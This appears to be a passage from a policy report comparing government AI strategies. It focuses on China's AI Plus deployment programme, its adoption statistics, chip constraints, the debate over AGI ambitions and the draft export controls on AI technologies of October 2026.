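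The government's original budget for the mission shows its priorities more clearly than the guidelines do. Computing power received about 44 percent of the money, while "Safe and Trusted AI" received 0.2 percent. Some gap is expected because chips cost far more than researchers. But the safety share is only about 200 million rupees (roughly $2.3 million) over five years, which would fund Britain's institute for less than two weeks.

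### How the governments compare

The table also includes the United States and China. Its third column lists the duties that apply to developers of advanced or general-purpose models.

| | Main AI law | Binding safety duties | Testing body | Adoption target | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | AI Office, which can demand access | 75% of companies using AI, cloud or big data by 2030 | About €30 billion for gigafactories, part of it private |
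| Britain | None | None | AI Security Institute | No percentage in the 2025 plan | About £2 billion for the plan; £60 million a year for the institute |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | None with penalties | AI Safety Institute | 80% of people, but only in a draft | Over ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Safety requirements for the largest models; fines on hold | AI Safety Research Institute | 70% of industry by 2030 | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 |
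| India | None | None | AI Safety Institute | None in the guidelines | Over 100 billion rupees over five years |
| United States | No general federal law; three state laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports, in some states | CAISI, since renamed | None in the Action Plan | About $10 million a year for testing; far more for defence AI |
| China | No general law, but binding regulations | Content tests and labels for public services | Several state-backed bodies | 90% use of AI devices and agents by 2030 | Spread over many programmes |

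The spending figures cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be used to rank the governments, but they do show that all five spend far less on testing models than on computing power and adoption. The adoption targets are also hard to compare, because South Korea's measures use by industry, Japan's draft target measured use by individuals, and China's measures use of particular products. Still, China is not the only country to consider a numerical target for spreading AI.

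None of the five governments puts safety first in its strategy or spending. The EU does so in law, since it alone requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and can take a model off the market if they do not comply. South Korea would come second on this measure if it enforced its Act. Britain leads in capacity to test models. Its institute has examined frontier systems for three years, while the European Commission has had its full powers for four months.

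The EU's lead is the less secure of the two because the Commission has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules. If the Commission concludes that the Act doesn't cover internal testing, the strictest AI law in the table won't apply to the incidents that have most alarmed governments this year.

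## What does China's deployment policy contain, and what has it achieved?

China's main deployment policy is AI Plus, a ten-year programme for spreading AI through the economy, society and government. The number of people in China who use AI has grown quickly since the programme began. AI's effect on the work of Chinese firms is much less clear. Officials publish several adoption rates that measure different things and have not explained how they will measure their best-known target.

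### The AI Plus plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan on 26 August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which CSET has translated, covers six fields:

- science and technology, including AI models that speed up research
- industry, which takes in farming and services as well as factories
- consumption, such as AI phones, connected cars and smart home devices
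- people's livelihoods, including virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis and emotional companionship
- governance, from supervising public tenders to disaster warnings and policing
- global cooperation, including open-source AI and help for poorer countries

The policy has three stages. By 2027, China should have achieved "broad and deep integration" of AI with these fields, and the "penetration rate" of certain AI products should exceed 70 percent. By 2030, that rate should exceed 90 percent, and AI should be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China should have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and smart society. The policy sets no number for this last goal, so officials can decide for themselves whether China has met it.

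Eight more sections deal with what this requires: better models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open-source software, skilled people, supportive policy and security. The security section covers false outputs, biased algorithms and models whose workings nobody can inspect. Safety gets about as little space as in the American plan, though China's binding rules on AI are in other documents. Gong Ke was right that AI Plus doesn't mention AGI, but wrong about chips, because the section on computing power supports "breakthrough innovation in AI chips".

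### What would 70 percent mean?

The 70 and 90 percent targets apply to "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". Terminals are products such as AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearable devices. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The Chinese wording, repeated by state television's finance channel (央视财经, *事关新质生产力，中共中央、国务院重磅发布*, 2026), includes *deng* (等), roughly "and the like", so similar applications may count too.

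Many people quote the targets as a share of the economy. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025), for example, describes applications spreading across 90 percent of "wide swaths" of the economy. That would be a far more ambitious goal than the actual target, which a steelworks could help to meet if its staff all carried AI phones, even if it used no AI to make steel.

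It isn't clear what the percentage is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, found no guidance on how to measure penetration. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that he asked several people about the rate, including some Chinese specialists in law or policy. They disagreed about whether it covers the six fields or the whole economy, and most added that the text was unclear.

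Officials could truthfully report very different figures depending on which measure they choose. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who each own one phone and replace it every four years, so shops sell 250 phones a year. If 70 percent of this year's new phones have AI built in and no older phones do, the town has 175 AI phones, or 17.5 percent of the phones in use. If half their owners ever try the AI features, fewer than 9 percent of the townspeople will have used them.

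Adoption of agents is even harder to measure, because there is no obvious total to divide by. One firm may run a single agent and another a thousand. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, wants the industry to count the agents that complete tasks each day, instead of counting users or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported an estimate on this basis of 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and 79.4 million in 2026. Such a count can show growth, but it can't show whether China has reached its 70 percent target.

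Sheehan thinks the targets are close to impossible to hit and matter mainly as a signal to officials and companies.

### How a goal in Beijing becomes local action

Sheehan compares plans like AI Plus to a call and response. The leadership announces a priority without setting a budget or saying exactly who must do what. Ministries, local governments, universities and companies then respond with their own projects. Officials who advance a national priority can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion, which gives them a personal reason to take part.

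China's 2017 national AI plan prompted a wide range of responses. Police in one Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people across security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan in research subsidies. Sheehan, who was talking to Chinese entrepreneurs and investors at the time, thinks many such projects were wasteful but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry's development.

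The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, drafted AI Plus and coordinates the work. Plans for individual sectors soon followed, including the NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) and a plan for schools and universities that CSET translated as the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*. Local governments adapt these plans to their own industries. Chongqing, for example, has a five-year AI plan that emphasises robots and agents for particular industries.

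Local governments can use public funds to make AI cheaper through vouchers. A compute voucher covers part of a small company's bill for renting time on a data centre's AI chips, and a model voucher covers part of the cost of using an AI model. The central government encourages both but leaves it to local governments to offer them.

Pilot bases are meant to help small manufacturers, which can rarely afford to find out by trial and error whether an AI system works. A base tests applications in one industry and turns the successful ones into standards or packages that others can buy. China has more than 30 national bases, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan that will try AI in 20 demonstration projects for software that factories use to design products, control production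 and manage the business.

State-owned firms are the easiest for the government to mobilise because it appoints their leaders. They can also be very large customers for AI developers. State Grid's power company in Tai'an uses AI to look for 12 kinds of fault in drone photographs of power lines on the steep slopes of Mount Tai. Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026) quotes an employee as saying that the system had found 31 hazards in the scenic area this year and made patrols seven times as efficient. Few state firms are so well suited to AI, though, and Sheehan points out that state firms aren't known for technical talent or for adapting quickly.

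The main weakness in this system is that local governments are short of money. They used to earn a lot from selling land, but those sales have collapsed along with the housing boom. Sheehan cites estimates that government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to about 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments have stopped paying employees and contractors on time. A city in that position can announce an AI programme but may be unable to fund it.

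Richer places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are under less financial strain, and most of the AI companies are there. Some useful measures also cost very little. For example, AI Plus calls for more tolerance of failed trials, which gives officials some political cover to approve a hospital AI experiment that might fail.

### From the ministry to a factory in Qingdao

Manufacturing has one of the most detailed sector plans. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies published it in January 2026, and the industry minister has called "AI + Manufacturing" a mandatory goal, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*.

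MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets numerical targets for 2027, but they measure outputs rather than productivity gains. The targets are three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications for others to copy and 1,000 benchmark companies.

An appendix to the plan lists uses of AI by industry. Steelmakers should use it to adjust production settings and trace defects, cement plants to control their kilns, and clothing makers to measure yarn tension to within microns. The plan also calls for companies to appoint chief data officers and organize their data, because an AI system trained on incomplete or inconsistent records will give poor advice.

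Preparing data can take longer than installing the AI. The Ruilijie metal works in Qingdao makes parts for household appliances, including washing machine front panels, which are scrapped if they are even slightly off specification. Before the factory could use an AI system to program its production, a team of 80 spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings. The factory's manager told Xinhua that developing a new order now takes about a week less and that fewer defects save over 3 million yuan (about $450,000) a year.

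That is a real gain, but perhaps a slow one. If each member of the team cost 100,000 yuan a year, the data work alone cost 8 million yuan, or more than two and a half years of savings at 3 million yuan a year. The drawings will remain useful, and a second factory might copy the method for less. But a workshop with 30 employees could not have started the project, which is why the ministry wants specialist service companies to do this work for many customers.

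It is also hard to credit the policy with the factory's result. The data work took a year and the system was running by November 2026, so the project must have begun before MIIT published its plan. Losing money on scrap would have given the manager enough reason to start it without the ministry's encouragement.

*AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, describes a darkened workshop where an unmanned assembly line turns out an air conditioner every seven seconds. China has more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, where AI commonly inspects products, monitors production and diagnoses faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told the newspaper that cost, demanding data and reliability requirements, and differences between production lines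 are bigger obstacles to wider use in manufacturing than weak AI models.

### The Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. It guides officials' work until 2030 and mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. The plan includes the AI Plus programme, which previously rested on a State Council document and now also has the backing of the country's main economic plan.

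Under the plan, core digital industries, which make and sell digital technology, should produce 12.5 percent of GDP. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* puts their share in the previous plan period at just over 10.5 percent. China could reach the target by selling more electronics and software, even if its furniture makers and hospitals used no more AI than they do now.

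The plan covers regulation as well as promotion. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that regulation is prominent in the chapter on new industries, which include robots and other AI with a physical body.

### The guidelines of October 2026

On 9 October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth from new technology and higher productivity. Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) gives the full Chinese text. One of its 19 measures is to implement AI Plus "comprehensively" by transforming older industries with AI and promoting connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. The same paragraph calls for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

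Under the guidelines, officials also must not create bubbles or neglect established industries in a search for novelty. According to Xinhua's official summary, *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), people will be held strictly to account if a rush into the same projects or "blind investment" causes major losses.

An NDRC official said the guidelines were correcting problems that had already appeared, including investment with no basis in local conditions and a rush into new industries (朱, 2026, *全面实施“人工智能+”！这份关于新质生产力的《意见》印发*). This is unusually direct evidence of waste because it comes from the agency that runs AI Plus. But the official was talking about new industries in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the wasted money went on AI.

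The warning will be hard to reconcile with how these campaigns work. Officials who copied a neighbouring city's robotics park could once expect credit for supporting a national priority. They now risk punishment if the park loses a lot of money, even though AI Plus promised to tolerate failed experiments. Some officials will choose projects more carefully, while others may favour small projects that look good in publicity because those seem safest.

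Two weeks later the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment. One sentence in AI Plus had already called for assessments of the risk to jobs, and Sheehan singled it out as significant. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and Sheehan had heard that the NDRC was increasingly worried about unemployment.

The new guidelines go much further, with 18 tasks. According to the text in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), officials should:

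- give priority to AI in dangerous jobs and those short of workers
- control the scope and pace of AI use "cautiously" in industries that employ many people
- assess the effect on jobs when they review projects that need market-access approval and could cause heavy job losses
- encourage companies to warn affected workers before a large roll-out and help them find other work

The guidelines only encourage the last of these, so a company that gives no warning does not violate them. Even so, China's government, which wants AI in every industry, has told officials to slow it down in some. Neither the American Action Plan nor Japan's promotion law contains a comparable instruction.

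### How many people use AI?

By December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 percent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, according to China Innovation Watch. That was well over twice as many as a year earlier. By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, about half the population, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Both figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use.

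The centre surveys 30,000 people across 31 provinces by telephone, a large sample, but it defines generative AI broadly. According to China Innovation Watch's *China's gen-AI user base doubled in 6 months*, the definition covers chatbots, AI search and shopping tools, and AI features in phones, earbuds and glasses. Someone who asked a shopping app for advice once in March would count as a user in June.

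The table sets China beside the United States, the EU and Singapore, a small country with unusually high AI use.

| | People who use generative AI | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | 43% of the population, December 2025; about 50%, June 2026 | Over 30% of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan, end of 2025 |
| United States | About 55% of adults aged 18 to 64, August 2025 | About 17% of firms, late 2025 |
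| European Union | About 33% of people aged 16 to 74, 2025 | 20% of firms with at least 10 employees, 2025 |
| Singapore | About 61% of working-age people, late 2025 | 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5% of larger ones, 2024 |

The American figure for people comes from a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the EU figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the Singaporean figure is a Microsoft estimate. On these numbers, China was ahead of the EU in 2025 but behind the United States and Singapore. China's lead over the EU may be partly due to the periods covered, since Eurostat asked about the previous three months and China's survey about the previous six. But counting small children and the very old in the population lowers China's percentage.

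Using a single method for every country removes some of these differences. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 put Singapore at about 61 percent, the United States at 28 percent and China at 16 percent. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for devices not covered by that data, so it may well miss much of what people do on Chinese apps. But its figure for the United States, where it doesn't have this problem, is also only about half the one from the St. Louis survey, so the choice of method can matter as much as the country.

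### How many firms use AI?

Chinese officials have given at least three figures for business use of AI in recent weeks. The NDRC puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries at more than 80 percent, according to Xinhua. Another figure, from October, is that over a third of large manufacturers use AI in their core applications. The third is that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

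The first figure is undefined, so it could be the share of industries in which anyone uses AI, or the share of leading firms that use it somewhere. If one mine, one port and one steelworks each installed an AI camera system, AI would have reached all three industries but hardly any firms. The 30 percent figure is more useful because it covers a specified group of firms, though it also lacks a definition of what counts as using AI.

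Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that an MIIT official gave the same figure, over 30 percent, in December 2026. The ministry probably has no newer number, given how many programmes began this year, but adoption among these manufacturers may instead have grown slowly since the end of 2025.

Adoption figures from other countries cover different firms than China's do. Eurostat covers most of the business economy and includes any firm with ten or more employees, while China's 30 percent leaves out services and the smallest manufacturers. Leaving out small firms can raise a country's measured adoption rate considerably, because large firms are much more likely to use AI. In the EU, 55 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it in 2025, and the gap between large and small firms is even wider in Singapore.

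Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In autumn 2025, about 10 percent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. When the bureau asked instead about AI in any business function, the figure rose to about 17 percent within a few months. A law firm that used AI only to write job advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

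These figures do not show that China leads the world in using AI. It may lead in some kinds of factory automation, which surveys of chatbot users and small firms would not cover. But a country whose government emphasizes deployment does not necessarily use AI more. Americans seem to use generative AI at least as much as people in China do, even though the United States has no national target for adoption.

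### Shallow use

About 76 percent of China's internet users mainly use AI to ask questions, according to the same official survey. Asking a chatbot questions counts as using AI, but it is far from the "revolutionary leaps" in production that AI Plus promises.

State firms and local governments rushed to install models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Sheehan cites an assessment, published a few months later in the newsletter ChinAI, that this adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow". Zhu Keli, the founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, told the state news agency Xinhua that many earlier applications had never got beyond sample projects. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first and warns against rushing it into schools, hospitals and government.

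Some factories have had better results. In September the International Labour Organization reported efficiency gains of 20 to 30 percent at some Chinese manufacturers that had adopted AI. These manufacturers may not be typical, because firms with a success to report are easier to find than firms that have stopped using a system.

Singer predicted in September 2025 that AI Plus would fall short for lack of investment. He thought the internet campaign of the 2010s succeeded because payment and delivery apps already worked and companies only needed money to expand. AI in a hospital needs months or years of further development before it fits the staff's routines and the rules, and few investors were willing to wait. Sheehan's figures support this, with private investment in Chinese AI companies falling from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan also leaned towards expecting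 AI Plus to fall short, but thought China might still spread AI faster than the United States if its economy recovered or the technology became easier to install.

Both doubted that AI would become part of complicated work. The growth to 700 million users doesn't refute that, because people can download chatbots without using them for such work. The 10,000 smart factories are stronger evidence against it, but how strong depends on what AI does in each factory, and a factory can be labelled "advanced" without publishing that information.

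## Why does China put deployment first, and is it also trying to build the most capable AI?

China's government puts deployment first mainly because the country has a huge manufacturing sector to upgrade and an economy that can no longer grow by adding workers. A shortage of advanced chips has reinforced this priority but didn't cause it. Some of China's leading AI companies are also trying to build AGI, with some state money, but the central government hasn't put that goal ahead of its others.

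### Slower growth and a large industrial base

China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year in the 2000s. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 4.5 percent, helped by a boom in technology exports, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). The working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, so growth has to come from each worker producing more. An AI system that lets one technician look after ten machines instead of five would directly raise output per worker.

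But AI could also make some of China's economic problems worse. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, warns that automation may add to youth unemployment, and that more productive factories may flood a home market where demand is already weak. A country can have too many accounting graduates even while it lacks welders, and chatbots compete with the graduates. The ageing workforce therefore explains Beijing's long-term interest in AI better than its hurry to deploy it.

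China's industrial base is a stronger explanation. China makes over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so it has unusually many places to use AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, that China had a "complete industrial system" and "broad application scenarios". *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the official account of his remarks.

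Robots show what this base makes possible. The city government of Liuzhou, in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry's supply chains. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match this kind of production, even though they have some of the best software (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026, written for a US House committee). But building 1,000 robots doesn't prove that car makers have useful work for them.

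A shortage of chips can't be the original reason China put deployment first. According to Chan, China's 2017 national AI plan was already geared towards using AI in manufacturing, healthcare and government. The United States didn't restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China until five years later.

### Too few chips

China is far behind the United States in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI.

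Cottier and Bye worked mostly from satellite images. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

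Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

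Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. But the US government could restrict the rentals, and capacity spread over many sites is generally better for serving customers than for training one very large model.

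China also has plenty of electricity. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) puts the country's energy capacity at twice that of the United States, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that new power stations could help China narrow the gap in AI. Cheap power makes it easier to run Huawei's less efficient chips, but it can't make up for Huawei's limited chip production.

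Chinese developers have responded by making their models cheaper to run. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model on each piece of text. They also store the model's parameters less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs, according to Brookings. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, told the Davos panel on AI Plus that Moonshot had used 1 percent of the resources of leading laboratories to build a comparable model (Geopolitechs). Some of the saving may come from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, though Chan doesn't think it fully explains their progress.

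A shortage of chips only partly explains why China puts deployment first, because deployment needs chips too. Every question to a chatbot uses computing power, and Chinese demand is already so high that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage probably has more effect on the kind of AI that China deploys. For example, a factory can check washing machine panels for dents with a small model on a few modest chips.

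### Less money, and a Marxist vocabulary

Chinese companies also have less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan. A company with a smaller budget has more reason to sell something useful now than to spend years on a system that may never work.

This explanation has weakened in 2026. In June, DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time and raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of that. Investors will evidently now back a Chinese company that promises research before profit, though few others have DeepSeek's reputation.

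The Party's own ideas may also matter. In the AI Plus plan, the State Council expects AI to bring a revolutionary leap in "productive forces" and deep changes in "relations of production". These are Marx's terms for the labour, tools and knowledge that a society uses to make things, and for the arrangements under which people own and work with them. On this view, AI is valuable for what it adds to production.

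It is hard to tell how much this belief influences policy, because officials describe most technologies they favour in these terms. Japan's government is just as eager for its citizens and companies to use AI, and it isn't Marxist. The belief also doesn't rule out pursuing AGI, which would be the most powerful productive force if anyone built it.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

China's emphasis on deployment would make sense for any country that wants to be a great power, under a theory from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most from general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries, are the ones that spread them widely. Examples of these technologies include steam power, electricity and computing. He argues that this holds even if another country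 invented the technology or dominates its most glamorous industry.

This is because these technologies raise productivity mainly after people reorganize work around them. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades and many thousands of competent engineers. Ding therefore puts more weight on ordinary technical training than on star scientists.

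Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had excellent research universities, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits America's wide base of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and much of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it fell behind. He attributes this to America's larger supply of software and computer engineers.

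Ding's theory doesn't predict that China will win. In earlier work, he found that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and warned that people who judged China by its number of patents and papers were overrating it. The shallow use of AI in many Chinese offices fits that warning.

The theory rests on only three historical cases, so one clear example of a country that rose by monopolising an invention would seriously weaken it. AI may also differ from electricity in ways that reward the leader. AI can help to build better AI, so a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. If capable AI agents could install themselves and reorganise a firm's work, the country with the best models might need far fewer engineers to spread them. And a model that found weaknesses in every rival's computer networks could give its owner military power before it raised anyone's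 productivity.

The theory would also be in doubt if China spread AI through its economy much more thoroughly than the United States did and still had no faster productivity growth after ten or twenty years, but it is too early to test this.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors. Rinehart made a similar argument a year earlier, citing reports from the 2024 session of China's legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023. Gong Ke's remark that AI Plus never mentions AGI also supports this view, but he made it on a panel that a Chinese state broadcaster moderated for a foreign audience.

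*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that China's government pursues AGI and deployment together and expects each to help the other. Deployment brings in money and public support, while better models give companies more to deploy. Johnson traces general AI in Chinese policy from the 2017 national plan to a research institute that Beijing's city government backed in 2020. The city adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai published its own programme in April 2025.

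The local documents are Johnson's best evidence, but the Chinese term in them is ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the standard translation of AGI, but it literally means "general-purpose AI", which could describe any large language model. Some of the programmes look more like support for general-purpose AI than for AGI. Anhui province, for instance, gave prizes for applications of "general AI" and offered subsidies to winning teams that set up there.

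Johnson's reading of the national documents requires more guesswork. He concludes that AI Plus made "applied AGI" a national benchmark because it promotes AI agents and large models, but an agent that only books travel, for example, isn't AGI. Both sides rely on Xi's April 2025 speech, which shows how much interpretations can differ. Rinehart emphasises its call for AI that serves practical applications, while Johnson emphasises its call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

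Company leaders are much clearer about their aims. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the ultimate goal. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek works only on AGI and that its products are by-products. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* (姚, 2026) found no recording and no confirmation from DeepSeek, but *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) confirmed the transcript with a firm that had invested in the company. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so its exact numbers are less reliable than its general message, which matches Liang's earlier interviews.

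### What the money, chips and models suggest

China's response to American chip sales is some of the best evidence about the government's priorities. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. After Washington relaxed its ban on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, whereas a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would have bought every chip it could get.

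Johnson could reply that Beijing is taking a slower but safer route to the same goal, since Washington could stop selling chips at any time. Even if that is true, it would mean Beijing doesn't expect a few years' delay to decide the contest.

State investment suggests that China is also trying to build the most capable AI. The national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's June round, alongside companies such as Tencent and JD.com, so public money is helping to fund a laboratory whose founder says it exists to build AGI. But the fund may simply see DeepSeek as a good investment or a source of cheap models for Chinese industry. China also has a $138 billion national venture capital fund, and Chan names robots and other AI with a physical body as one of its key targets.

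Chinese companies also keep releasing models close to the frontier. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

Estimates of how far these models trail the best American ones vary. In April 2026, Chan put the gap at "several months or more". Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities, while Liang estimated 12 to 18 months, with about a twentieth of the computing power (凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026)). These last two estimates may not conflict, because the British one covers only cyber abilities in models that were already public, and Liang's was broader. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage of computing power, because he was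 asking investors to pay for more.

His plan for catching up is as ambitious as an American laboratory's. After AI agents, he expects systems that keep learning after deployment, and then systems that can develop their next version. If he is right about the last step, the race for capability matters more than it does in Ding's theory.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and others in biotechnology and solar power. The commerce ministry explained the draft to Xinhua, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives more details.

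| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data |
| Licence required | AI that helps find software flaws; installing a restricted model on servers abroad |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| Not covered | Access through websites, apps or programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

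A hospital in Brazil could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, but the developer would need a licence to install the model on the hospital's own servers. Companies have had to register some transfers since the day the draft came out. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.

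The ministry's main stated reason for the controls is the risk of misuse, such as attacks on power grids or government networks. The controls may also protect a commercial lead. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Trivium China, a research firm, said Beijing was trying to balance its models' competitiveness against security risks.

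The draft suggests that Beijing sees advanced models as both a product to spread and a possible weapon. If it cared only about applications and saw models as ordinary factory software, it would have little reason to guard them. But the draft isn't evidence of a race to AGI. AI that can write malware is dangerous even if it is far from AGI, and a government determined to keep its best AI to itself wouldn't offer automatic licences for giving models away.

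### What the state, the companies and the cities want

Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. Yu quotes an official slogan in which the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

The central government wants growth, control and independence from foreign suppliers. It supports capable models because they serve all three goals, and it will accept less computing power today to have its own chip industry later.

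The companies have different goals. DeepSeek wants AGI and, according to Liang, prices its models only high enough to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. Tencent sells cloud services and is willing to run other developers' models. Its executive Dowson Tong told the Davos panel that people tend to imagine AGI as one big system, when in practice industries use many different models. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported in January that leading figures in the industry were playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States.

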